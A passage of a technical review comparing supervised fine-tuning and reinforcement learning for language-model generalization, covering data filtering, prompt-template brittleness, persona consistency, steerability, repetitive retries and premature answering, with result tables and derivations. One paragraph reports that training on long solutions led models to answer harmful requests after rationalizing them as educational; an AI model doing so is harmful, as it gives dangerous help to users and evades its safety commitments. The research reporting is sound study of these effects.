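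The theorem explains how more varied data could help SFT, but it also gives RL an advantage that doesn't depend on a dataset. That advantage is probably exaggerated, because RL in the proof uses the exact probability of every correct answer, while GRPO learns only from the answers it samples. Eight samples per question would seldom include a solution that the model produces once in a thousand attempts.

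### Leaving out the hard examples

RL also learns from a different selection of questions, because a question has no effect in GRPO when the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. SFT has no such filter, so it also trains on questions that are far too hard for the model. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, argue that this filtering explains RL's advantage.

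They tested the idea on models that take both images and text. Each model answered every training question eight times. The researchers called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal-sized sets of each kind. After training on hard photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by 7.1 points on similar photographs but lost 14.1 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the same objects. After training on medium examples, it gained 7.3 points on similar photographs and 1.4 points on ImageNet-R.

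The next experiment compared SFT on filtered data with GRPO on the full dataset:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Average of four out-of-distribution tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all examples | 93.7 | 49.6 | 57.6 |
| GRPO, all examples | 90.8 | 51.4 | 59.5 |
| SFT, medium only | 92.2 | 55.8 | 60.4 |
| SFT, easy and medium | 91.4 | 55.9 | 61.1 |

Lu and colleagues report the last average as 62.10, but the four scores average 61.10. The correction cuts the lead over GRPO from 2.6 points to 1.6. GRPO's scores also dropped sharply at some points during training, so the size of the lead depends on when training stops.

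Hard examples did damage out of proportion to their number. They made up only 13.5% of the full ImageNet training set, but training on a set with just 5% hard examples gave an ImageNet-R score 3.7 points lower than training on a set with none. They also produced larger gradients than other examples, so each one changed the model more.

Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. When the researchers trained all the parameters, SFT on unfiltered data did much worse, scoring 28.4 on ImageNet-R with the 7B model, while filtered SFT and GRPO both scored about 47. With the 3B model, GRPO beat filtered SFT by 50.6 to 45.0, so filtered SFT did not always match RL.

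Hou and colleagues' results agree with this view in one respect. Training on their dataset of 10,000 solvable questions gave better scores outside mathematics than training on the larger set of 15,000, which included questions the model never solved during RL.

However, the experiment can't separate the harm of difficult questions from the harm of training on off-policy answers, which the model would not have given itself. An example counted as hard if the model did not produce the correct answer in eight attempts. When the answer is a one-word label, removing hard examples also removes most off-policy answers. The tests changed the images or the type of object description, and none measured how the models handle reworded instructions.

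### Training for longer on better solutions

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that some SFT models looked bad because researchers stopped training too early. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved in mathematics and become worse at following instructions, much as Huan and colleagues had found with the same base model and source of solutions. After eight passes, most of the losses had turned into gains.

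| Qwen3-14B-Base | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Programming | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| SFT, long solutions | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| SFT, same solutions without the long reasoning | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| SFT, lower-quality solutions (NuminaMath) | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |

The model in the last row was trained with the same loss and number of passes, so the difference between 68.9% and 52.8% on IFEval comes from the data. This is evidence about stability because IFEval measures whether models follow explicit requests about their output. It weakens the case that SFT on another model's solutions inevitably damages this ability.

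The recovery didn't happen everywhere. InternLM2.5-20B became much better at science but fell from 51.1% to 46.9% on IFEval. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the solutions without their substance. Long solutions also made models less safe. The models answered harmful requests after justifying it in their reasoning, for example by calling the answer educational.

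Ren and colleagues' results with longer training seem to contradict the card game results, where Jin and colleagues found that scores under new rules fell as SFT continued. The data probably explain the difference. Ren and colleagues used thousands of different problems with full reasoning, while the card game repeated one rule in every prompt. Longer training on a rule that never changes gives the model more practice at ignoring it.

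Two studies conflict more directly over repetition. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over about 2,500 examples with one pass over 20,000, using the same number of updates, and repetition gave better results on most tests. When Hou and colleagues held computation roughly constant, scores outside mathematics fell as they replaced new responses with repeated ones. However, Ren and colleagues varied the number of questions, while Hou and colleagues varied the number of responses to each question. The main SFT runs by Hou and colleagues also made only one pass through the data, so their models trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions may have stopped training during the early dip. If so, the low scores understate what such data can do.

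### How much SFT borrows from RL

In both main language-model studies, the best SFT data came from models already trained with RL. Lin and colleagues first trained a Qwen3-8B model with RL on each game, then sampled 16 responses per prompt from it and kept the correct ones as examples of reasoning. Hou and colleagues generated their data with an RL-trained version of the base model. SFT may have matched RL in these experiments by teaching models to imitate behavior first learned through RL.

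Hou and colleagues match the methods by the number of responses each trains on, but generating the SFT dataset with the RL-trained model required a complete RL run and then more sampling. The full SFT procedure therefore takes more compute than the RL run it is supposed to replace. Without responses from the RL-trained model, SFT trailed RL by 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base, even with the largest dataset.

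The Sokoban results are the best answer to this objection. The answer-only SFT data with varied prompts took its moves from a search program, without any RL. Models trained on it scored 84% to 92% on renamed moves, compared with 55% to 76% for RL, so varied instructions were enough for this kind of change. RL could matter more in the harder versions, where worked reasoning made most of the difference, but Lin and colleagues didn't compare that reasoning with reasoning from a model without task-specific RL.

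The filter used by Lu and colleagues requires the model to sample eight answers per question and a program to check them, as GRPO does, but only once, before training. With that step included, filtered SFT was about five times as fast as GRPO on ImageNet and three times as fast on locating objects.

Changing the loss can also help SFT, which is a problem for the strongest form of the data view. *On the Generalization of SFT* proposes multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token, a one-line change that beat standard SFT on several difficult tests. Under the usual loss, training on a token with probability $p$ raises its raw score (the number the model converts into a probability) by an amount proportional to $1-p$. With the change, the increase is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This factor falls from 0.5 to 0.25 for a token with probability 0.5, but from 0.99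 to about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01, so surprising tokens have almost no effect on the model.

Hard examples are those with answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability. A developer can limit their influence by choosing data that leaves them out or by using a different loss. Good results with filtered data therefore don't show that the standard SFT loss is harmless, because the filter may work by removing the examples on which that loss does harm.

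## The view that reward training brings its own brittleness

RL-trained models are brittle too, although the studies of training data treated RL's robustness as the standard for SFT to match. Lin and colleagues' RL model, for example, also did worse when the Sokoban moves had new names. Several researchers argue that training on rewards creates weaknesses the model didn't have before. They say RL ties a model to the wording of its training prompts, makes it less responsive to instructions about how to answer, and teaches habits that work for single questions but cause trouble in conversation. Much of the evidence comes from comparing a model before and after RL without testing an SFT model, so it can't show that SFT would have done less harm.

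### Practicing on one template

The best evidence on prompt wording comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on exam questions, medical images and scanned documents, then tested them on seven benchmarks from the same fields. The standard test uses the training template, while the stress test draws from up to 15 templates that word the same request differently. One GRPO baseline was trained on a single template and another on five.

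| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, standard | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stress | Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | Qwen3-VL-8B, stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 49.9 | 49.9 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| GRPO, one template | 52.2 | 49.2 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| GRPO, five templates | 51.5 | 50.4 | 57.0 | 56.1 |
| Prompt-Invariant RLVR | 52.8 | 52.7 | 58.4 | 57.8 |

On average, new templates did not lower the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score, but they lowered the single-template GRPO model's score by 2.9 points, more than it had gained from training. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, GRPO raised the score from 43.0 to 48.1 under the training template. Under other templates, the trained model scored 41.4, below the original model's 42.4. A developer who tested only the training template would have seen a clear improvement that many users would not get.

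Training on five templates reduced the loss to 1.1 points. The effect was smaller in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the single-template model lost 1.3 points and still scored slightly higher than the original. Tang and colleagues treat differences below about 1.5 points as inconclusive, so the evidence for brittleness comes mainly from the older model.

They offer two explanations. The first is that the usual reward mixes up correctness and format, because a response earns 1 only if it is both correct and in the requested form. Suppose a proportion $p_f$ of responses have the right form, a proportion $p_c$ have the right answer, and the two are independent. The share of the reward's variance that comes from correctness among well-formatted responses is then

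$$\frac{1-p_c}{1-p_f\,p_c}$$

If a model knows 80% of the answers but uses the right format only half the time, only a third of the reward signal trains it to answer correctly, and the rest trains it to use the right format. The share that trains correctness rises to 83% once the model gets the format right 95% of the time.

The second explanation is that a model that follows format instructions and one that has memorized a format can earn the same training reward. For example, two models might both know every answer, but one puts its answer wherever the prompt asks, while the other always puts it in a box. Both earn full reward if every training prompt asks for a box, but the second model scores 20 points lower than the first if 20% of test prompts ask for something else.

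This argument is sound, but it isn't specific to RL. An SFT model trained on boxed answers could reach the same low loss either way, and the Sokoban models that kept writing "left" are an example. The argument also shows only that a brittle model can be optimal in training. We would need experiments to find out whether RL tends to produce one.

Prompt-Invariant RLVR, the method in the last row of the table, trains on the same five templates and makes several changes to GRPO. Its main reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right form and −1 if the checker can't find an answer, with a tiny bonus if the response's meaning fits the correct answer. It also searches for a small change to the instruction's embeddings (the numbers that represent its words inside the model) that lowers the expected reward. The model then trains on the altered instruction, while a KL penalty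 keeps its responses close to its responses to the original. The search adds about 25% to training time.

The method removed nearly all of the loss in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the five templates may account for most of that improvement. On the three exam benchmarks, the average change under new templates was −2.3 points for single-template GRPO, −0.6 with five templates, 0.0 with five templates and the new reward, and +0.6 with the full method. The last three results are too close to separate, and Tang and colleagues say they can't establish that either the new reward or the search is necessary. Varying the prompts also fixed most of the Sokoban failure in SFT.

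A harsher test added irrelevant sentences, altered images and turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. Average scores fell by 11.4 points for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 14.8 for single-template GRPO, 13.5 for five-template GRPO and 12.9 for the full method. Even the original model lost 47 points on one benchmark, so the drops mostly reflect harder questions. Still, every RL model lost more on average than the original.

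### Keeping the answer and losing the character

A stable model should also adapt when a prompt asks for something different. Adding a persona prompt such as "You are a kindergartener" to a mathematics problem tests both adaptation and stability, because the model should change how it talks but keep the same answer.

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue in *PerMix-RLVR* that RLVR makes models steadier across personas but worse at staying in character. They measure steadiness by dividing a model's accuracy under its worst persona by its accuracy under its best, so a score of 1 means the persona makes no difference. Among released models, the Qwen3 family scored higher than Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and the researchers link this to Qwen3's use of RLVR. However, only the largest of the five Qwen3 models they tested went through RLVR. The smaller ones learned from larger models' outputs, which is closer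 to SFT.

Their evidence on character has a similar weakness, because it compares two models that differ in size, pretraining and much else besides RLVR. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B solved problems while playing a kindergartener, an LLM judge found Llama more childlike in 50% of comparisons and Qwen more childlike in 33%.

A controlled experiment by Oh and colleagues is more informative. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested each version on harder problems from MATH500 under 16 personas, and used a separate role-play benchmark to measure how consistently it kept its assigned identity.

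| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Stability | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| SFT | 30.3% | 37.2% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| SFT, random personas | 33.0% | 35.3% | 0.880 | 2.88 |
| SFT, random personas, answers in character | 24.8% | 41.2% | 0.591 | 3.31 |
| RLVR, random personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

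The stability scores differ somewhat from the ratio of the first two columns, probably because the researchers averaged over five runs.

These results contradict the claim that RLVR gives more stability than SFT. The SFT model was steadier because its best score fell by 8.8 points while its worst barely moved. RLVR raised both scores, so a developer would prefer the RLVR model even though its stability score is lower.

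The results also give little reason to attribute the loss of role-play consistency to RL. RLVR lowered consistency by 0.13, compared with 0.66 for SFT. The SFT model had learned to imitate GSM8K's written solutions, regardless of the style a persona might have called for.

Oh and colleagues explain how RLVR could weaken a persona even though its reward doesn't depend on style. In a simplified model of their own, a response has a style $s$, and the model solves problem $x$ in that style with probability $\mu(s,x)$. The best policy under the RL objective then changes the probability of each style as follows:

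$$\pi^*(s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\,\big[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s,x)\big]$$

Suppose a childlike style and a textbook style start equally likely, and the model solves 20% of problems in the first and 90% in the second. With $\beta=0.5$, the bracket is 2.3 for the childlike style and 6.8 for the textbook style. After training, the model uses the childlike style a quarter of the time. RLVR would therefore suppress a style only to the extent that it is associated with wrong answers.

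The proposed remedy is to put a randomly chosen persona in each training prompt and otherwise run GRPO as usual. In the simplified model, this raises a persona's accuracy from $\mu$ to $e^{1/\beta}\mu/(e^{1/\beta}\mu+1-\mu)$. With the same $\beta$, two personas would rise from 60% and 90% to 92% and 99%, which would raise stability from 0.67 to 0.93. Weak personas gain the most because they have the most room to improve.

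In the experiment, which tested models on personas not used in training, training with random personas raised the worst-case score from 34.0% to 41.0% and role-play consistency to 3.41, above the original model's 3.19. SFT forced a choice between the two goals, because training on plain answers made the model steadier while training on in-character answers improved its role-play. RLVR avoided this trade-off, probably because the reward allows any style in which the model still solves the problem.

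### Losing the other side of an argument

A model can also become too stable in its opinions. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favor one side of everyday choices that reflect cultural values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. They then told the models which side to take, and counted a question as steerable only if the model chose each side when told to.

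All the methods they tried reduced steerability:

- **SFT.** Llama-3.1 could follow both instructions on 88% of held-out questions before training, 27% after 48 updates and 0.9% at the end.
- **DPO.** With GPT-4.1 mini, steerability stayed above 80% when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 2 and fell below 25% when it was 0.05.
- **RL from human feedback.** Steerability in Llama-3.1 declined at every setting, and faster when the KL penalty was weaker.

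These figures can't be used to rank the methods. The researchers warn that they have no common scale for how strongly each method optimizes the model, and the comparison involves two different base models. The RL runs were also unusual. Each question had only two permitted answers, so the researchers calculated the expected reward exactly instead of training the model on sampled responses. If RL's advantage comes from on-policy data, this experiment would not show it.

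The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. An LLM judge rated how well each response followed the instruction, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The original model averaged 6.28. After SFT, the average was 5.85 over both instructions and 5.12 when the instruction went against the trained side. A model that almost never chose the other option in multiple choice could still argue for it. The RL models did worse than the SFT model, averaging between 4.30 and 5.50 over both instructions. But the judge rejected up to a third of the answers at some RL settings as malformed, and the loss was larger under some strong KL penalties than under weak ones, the reverse of the multiple-choice result. Both findings make it hard to attribute the loss to the pursuit of reward.

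Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the models refused to take the other side or could no longer tell which answer represented it. Most failures were of the second kind. After SFT, the share of questions on which Llama-3.1 could match both answers to their viewpoints fell from 76% to 11%. The researchers then trained the SFT models only to identify which answer fits which viewpoint. Steerability rose to 95%, and the models still chose the trained side on 90% of questions when the prompt named no side. This quick recovery suggests that SFT had made the ability hard to access rather than erased it, although the prompts in the later training resembled the steering prompts, which may have helped.

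The RL objective gives a reason to expect lopsided answers. If one answer scores $\Delta$ more than another, the optimal policy multiplies its odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, which is about 400 for a gap of 0.3 and $\beta=0.05$. Disagreement among annotators doesn't necessarily prevent this. When a quarter of the preference labels went against the majority, the reward models still nearly always scored the majority's answer higher. Under the weakest penalty, the resulting models chose the majority's answer on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous and 70% when they were split 55 to 45.

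### The same wrong answer five times

In conversation, a narrow range of responses can keep a model from correcting itself. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the Liu and colleagues who tested the mediator) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with PPO on single mathematics questions. They then gave it up to five attempts at each question, replying "try again" after each wrong answer. In nearly 70% of the cases where it failed, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

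They also compared released models before and after RL, counting what share of their answers were new in the conversation:

| RL algorithm | Model size | Distinct answers before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32B | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| PPO | 7B | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5B | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5B | 34.0% | 24.3% |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO. The share fell in every case, but each row is a different model, so the table can't show which algorithm lowers it most. The 15.4% is also puzzling, because even one distinct answer in five attempts would be 20%. This test must have allowed more attempts or left some answers out of the count.

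Liu and colleagues attribute the repetition to low policy entropy, which means that the model puts most of its probability on a few responses. Let $q(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$. The chance that two independent answers match is the sum of $q(y)^2$, which is also the average value of $q(y)$ over the model's own answers. Writing $q(y)$ as $e^{\log q(y)}$ gives a lower bound, because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average:

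$$\sum_y q(y)^2=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\log q(y)}\big]\;\ge\; e^{\mathbb{E}[\log q(y)]}=e^{-H(q)},\qquad H(q)=-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)$$

Take a model that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and two others with probability 0.05 each. Its entropy is

$$H=-(0.9\log 0.9+2\times 0.05\log 0.05)\approx 0.095+0.300=0.394$$

so the chance of a repeat is at least $e^{-0.394}$, or 67%. The exact chance is $0.9^2+2\times0.05^2$, or 81.5%. Over five attempts, the model would give the same answer every time in $0.9^5$, or 59%, of conversations. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, that would happen in only 1.5%.

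The calculation assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw from the same distribution, as if the earlier answer and the words "try again" were not in the model's context. A model that responds to feedback could have low entropy and still rarely repeat itself. It might give answer A with probability 0.99 at first, then answer B with probability 0.99 after being told that A was wrong. A model can also repeat itself more than the formula predicts, because having an answer in its context may make it more likely to give that answer again. The bound therefore shows how much repetition to expect from a model that doesn't respond to feedback. It doesn't show that RL makes a model unresponsive, and it applies equally to an SFT model with low entropy.

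Tang and colleagues report a result that fits this account. On a set of radiology questions, single-template GRPO raised accuracy with one attempt from 64.7% to 73.5%. The chance of at least one right answer in eight independent attempts fell slightly, from 77.0% to 75.7%, so extra attempts helped less after RL than before it.

### Did single-question training make conversations worse?

In tests by Liu and colleagues, training on single questions usually improved models' scores over several attempts, although the paper concludes that such training impairs reasoning over several turns. They trained five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on single mathematics questions and tested them on nine benchmarks with five attempts per question. The proportion of questions solved rose in 37 of the 45 combinations of model and benchmark and fell in seven. Repetition reduced what the models gained from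 further attempts, but better first answers usually more than made up for it.

All seven declines were on multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MMLU-Pro or GPQA). Varied answers help on these tests when a model gets several attempts, because even a model that knew nothing would get any four-option question right within four attempts if it never repeated an answer. The declines may partly reflect fewer lucky guesses.

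The proposed remedy is to include retries in training. The model answers a question, receives "try again" after each wrong answer, and continues until it is right or has used five turns. The reward for a correct answer on turn $t$ is $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma=0.5$ it is 0.5 on the first turn and 0.125 on the third. A penalty of $\lambda(1-E/T)$, where $E$ is the number of distinct answers in $T$ turns, discourages repetition. If two of three answers are the same, the penalty is $\lambda/3$.

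| Questions solved within five attempts | Mathematics: before RL | Single-question RL | RL with retries | MMLU: before RL | Single-question RL | RL with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.9% | 74.8% | 83.6% | 52.3% | 43.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% | 75.2% | 66.8% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4% | 85.1% | 93.0% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 80.5% |

Training with retries beat single-question RL in 39 of the 45 combinations. Liu and colleagues report a gain of up to 14% in success over five turns, though the advantage was closer to 6% when they compared each method at its peak. The model trained with retries also did better with only one attempt, so the improvement didn't come only from guessing more widely. During training with the repetition penalty, the share of distinct answers rose from 80% to more than 90%.

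In this experiment, "Try again" always means that the last answer was wrong, because the conversation ends as soon as the model is right. The model therefore never practices defending a correct answer, and it would lose no reward in training if it learned to change its answer whenever a user objected. That habit could raise the abandonment rate when users sometimes doubt correct answers. Crediting RL for the improvement also requires comparing it with other methods that train on whole conversations.

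### Answering before the facts are in

RLVR could also encourage a model to answer too early. In standard training, every question is complete, so a request for more information gets no reward, while a guess sometimes gets a reward of 1. This doesn't teach a model when to wait. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, argue that RLVR makes models overconfident in this way and therefore more likely to get lost in conversation.

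They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with standard GRPO and counted the kinds of replies the models gave in conversations that began with an incomplete problem. After RLVR, the models made more direct attempts at an answer and asked fewer questions. As Laban and colleagues had found, conversations with a later first attempt ended with better results. This supports the claim about overconfidence, but their own scores contradict the claim that RLVR impairs conversation:

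| Model | Single-turn mathematics, average of six benchmarks | Sharded conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| After standard RLVR | 22.9 | 26.1 |
| After ICPO | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| After standard RLVR | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| After ICPO | 38.2 | 55.4 |

Standard RLVR improved the conversation scores by 9 and 12 points, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better mathematics. That is plausible, but a model that solves more problems in conversation hasn't become worse at conversation overall, even if the gain comes from better mathematics. It may still lose a larger share of its single-turn ability in conversation than it did before training. Testing that would require scores on the same school mathematics problems given in one message, but the six single-turn benchmarks contain harder problems.

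Illocution-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ICPO) adds incomplete questions to the training data. To create them, another model, DeepSeek-V3, removes one or two facts from a problem so that it can't be solved. In the therapy example, it might remove the hourly price. DeepSeek-V3 also classifies the trained model's replies to these questions. A reply gets a reward of 1 if it asks a question, discusses the problem, expresses uncertainty or refuses to answer, and 0 if it attempts a direct answer. For complete questions, the model still gets a reward of 1 only for a correct answer.

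The paper reports an average improvement of 75% in conversation and in one place explicitly gives RLVR as the baseline. Its table shows that the 75% is instead relative to the untrained models, whose scores ICPO raised by 93% and 56%. Compared with standard RLVR, ICPO raised scores by 26% and 17%, an average of about 21%. That is still a useful gain, and ICPO achieved it without lowering scores on the single-turn benchmarks.

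However, the reward is crude because it gives a flat refusal the same score as a precise question about the missing price. It also encourages waiting, which helps in sharded conversations but might make the ICPO model seem slower and more annoying to a user who omitted a detail that any reasonable person could guess.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether higher entropy alone would solve the problem. Entropy fell to about 0.1 during standard RLVR and stayed around 0.3 with ICPO. They trained the 7B model with four other modifications of RLVR intended to keep its responses varied, and these scored between 47.7 and 51.6 in conversations, compared with 47.2 for standard GRPO and 55.4 for ICPO. More varied responses helped a little, but ICPO's practice with incomplete questions helped more. A model can vary its guesses without learning to hold back, and only ICPO's training data included cases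 where holding back was the right response.

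## Does supervised fine-tuning make a model more or less sensitive to wording?

Developers often fine-tune a model for a single task with an instruction that never changes. Results in *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) suggest that this makes the model less sensitive to wording, although the researchers say it makes the model much less robust to other wordings. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on five tests of common sense and reading, then measured its accuracy under 50 unfamiliar prompts for each. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell on all five tests, from an average of 8.4 percentage points before fine-tuning to 4.8 after SFT on one human-written prompt. The fine-tuned models were still fairly sensitive to wording.

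Released models show the same pattern. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that instruction-tuned versions were less sensitive than base versions. Their measure divides a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from sets of words. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. Their joint contribution is

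$$I=v(\text{both})-v(\text{green only})-v(\text{hand only})+v(\text{neither})$$

where $v$ is the score when only those words are visible. The sensitivity of a model is the average relative change in its larger contributions when the template changes. Most of these contributions shifted substantially even when the answer stayed the same.

Qin and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity to SFT, but developers often add preference training or RL after SFT before releasing a model. Comparing the same model just before and just after SFT better isolates the effect of SFT.

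### One instruction, three model sizes

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. In the task, which comes from web search, the model reads a query and a passage and answers "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Each training run used the same 10,000 query-passage pairs and a single instruction. A short instruction asked whether the passage answers the query, and a detailed one added that a passage merely on the same topic is irrelevant.

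For each test query, the model ranked 100 passages by how much more probable "Relevant" was than "Irrelevant". The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are at the top of the first ten. Choi repeated the test with ten paraphrased instructions that were absent from training. The results after SFT are averages over three random seeds:

| Model and training | Mean score | Worst wording | Best wording | Standard deviation |
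|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before SFT | 0.375 | 0.200 | 0.475 | 0.0905 |
| 1.7B, short instruction | 0.524 | 0.480 | 0.555 | 0.0265 |
| 1.7B, detailed instruction | 0.502 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.0299 |
| 4B, before SFT | 0.638 | 0.568 | 0.691 | 0.0332 |
| 4B, short instruction | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.741 | 0.0143 |
| 4B, detailed instruction | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.728 | 0.0152 |
| 8B, before SFT | 0.710 | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.0126 |
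| 8B, short instruction | 0.741 | 0.727 | 0.751 | 0.0086 |
| 8B, detailed instruction | 0.729 | 0.690 | 0.746 | 0.0189 |

SFT reduced the standard deviation by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models by raising the low scores. After training on the short instruction, both models scored higher with their worst wording than the original models had with their best.

The 8B model was much steadier before SFT, and SFT had no reliable effect on its sensitivity. The standard deviation fell with the short instruction and rose with the detailed one, but both 95% confidence intervals include zero. The difference between these two changes is reliable (0.0103, interval 0.0021 to 0.0173). Both are measured from the same original model, so the uncertainty about that model's sensitivity cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The difference had the same sign for all three seeds, and a third instruction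 of intermediate length differed from the short one by almost the same amount.

Training with the detailed instruction still improved the 8B model's score under eight of the ten wordings. The score fell under the other two, including a drop from 0.702 to 0.690 with the very brief "Does the passage answer the query?" Choi's three training instructions differ in both length and explicitness, so the experiment can't show which of these matters.

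Other evidence suggests that the choice of training instruction has effects that scores on the trained task don't show. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on one task using 21 versions of its instruction, all with the same meaning. Scores were nearly equal on that task but very different on other tasks. In one experiment with Llama-2-7B-chat, the largest gap between versions was 156% of the original instruction's score on a task learned earlier and 110% on an unseen task. Versions that gave the model a lower loss before training tended to do less damage. Shi and colleagues did not reword the test instructions, so their results don't directly explain Choi's.

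Choi also tested two models from other families. SFT lowered Gemma-2-9B's standard deviation from 0.0086 to 0.0059 with the short instruction and to 0.0083 with the detailed one. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, but the difference in Gemma-2-9B is too small to be reliable. Mistral-7B's standard deviation fell from 0.0174 to 0.0165 and 0.0155, respectively. Mistral-7B started out more sensitive than Qwen3-8B but improved very little, so SFT doesn't always make a sensitive model much steadier.

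### Two ways to read the same answers

Choi repeated the experiment on product search, where Qwen3-8B judged whether a product matched a query. The model wrote its answer in one version, while in the other a program picked the label to which the model gave the higher probability.

| Standard deviation of accuracy | Written answer | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 0.0121 | 0.0136 |
| SFT on the first instruction | 0.0141 | 0.0119 |
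| SFT on the second instruction | 0.0171 | 0.0138 |

SFT appears to make a model more sensitive to wording when it writes its answer, but not under forced choice. Badly formatted answers can't explain this, because 99.8% of the written answers began with a valid label. Average accuracy was also nearly the same under both methods.

These differences are small, and Choi gives no confidence intervals for them. All the accuracies before SFT are multiples of 1/600, which suggests a test of 600 items. If so, the largest increase, from 0.0121 to 0.0171, equals three items.

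The ten test instructions included the two used for training, and each model did best with the one it was trained on. When each model's training instruction is excluded, the standard deviation of the average scores for written answers falls from 0.012 to 0.008 in the first model and rises from 0.012 to 0.015 in the second. Part of the apparent increase in sensitivity therefore comes from better performance on the familiar wording, so the experiment is weak evidence that SFT made the model brittle.

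### Training on many wordings

Wei and colleagues propose prompt-agnostic fine-tuning (PAFT), which keeps the usual SFT loss but switches to another randomly chosen prompt every few training steps. Ten language models wrote the prompts for each task, and the researchers set aside 400 for training and 50 for testing.

With four steps per prompt, Llama-3-8B averaged 87.5% accuracy across the five tests, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 81.9% and 4.8 points for SFT on the human-written prompt. The paper's main table uses the best setting for each test and reports a standard deviation of 1.57, but its five figures average 1.2. In most cases, about ten prompts were enough for good results. The same language models wrote the training and test prompts, so real users' prompts would probably differ more from the training prompts than the test prompts did.

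Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, ran a harder test, with new tasks as well as new prompts. They fine-tuned four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others covering different kinds of task, such as choosing the likelier cause of an event. They took the prompt templates from PromptSource and removed those that changed the task. Rouge-L, the main score, measures how many words a response shares with the correct answer in the same order.

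They compared four ways of choosing the examples for a batch, the group of examples behind one training update. They also tested two methods, PPCL and CoIN, that add a second objective to the loss. The table shows each model's score under its worst template, averaged over the test datasets:

| Training | What a batch contains | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
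| Single template | One template per dataset | 0.308 | 0.210 | 0.416 | 0.519 |
| Shuffled | A random mix of templates | 0.406 | 0.310 | 0.485 | 0.458 |
| All in one batch | Every template for each example | 0.452 | 0.379 | 0.467 | 0.464 |
| One at a time | Examples with the same template | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.462 | 0.493 |
| PPCL | Templates plus a consistency objective | 0.368 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0.470 |
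| CoIN | Templates plus a contrastive objective | 0.392 | 0.302 | 0.480 | 0.530 |

Using one template at a time raised the worst score by 14 and 15 points in the two small models and by 5 points in Qwen3-8B. Extra training doesn't explain the small models' gains, because five passes over the single-template data raised their worst scores by only 5 and 3 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, CoIN raised the worst score by 1 point, and every other method that used several templates lowered it.

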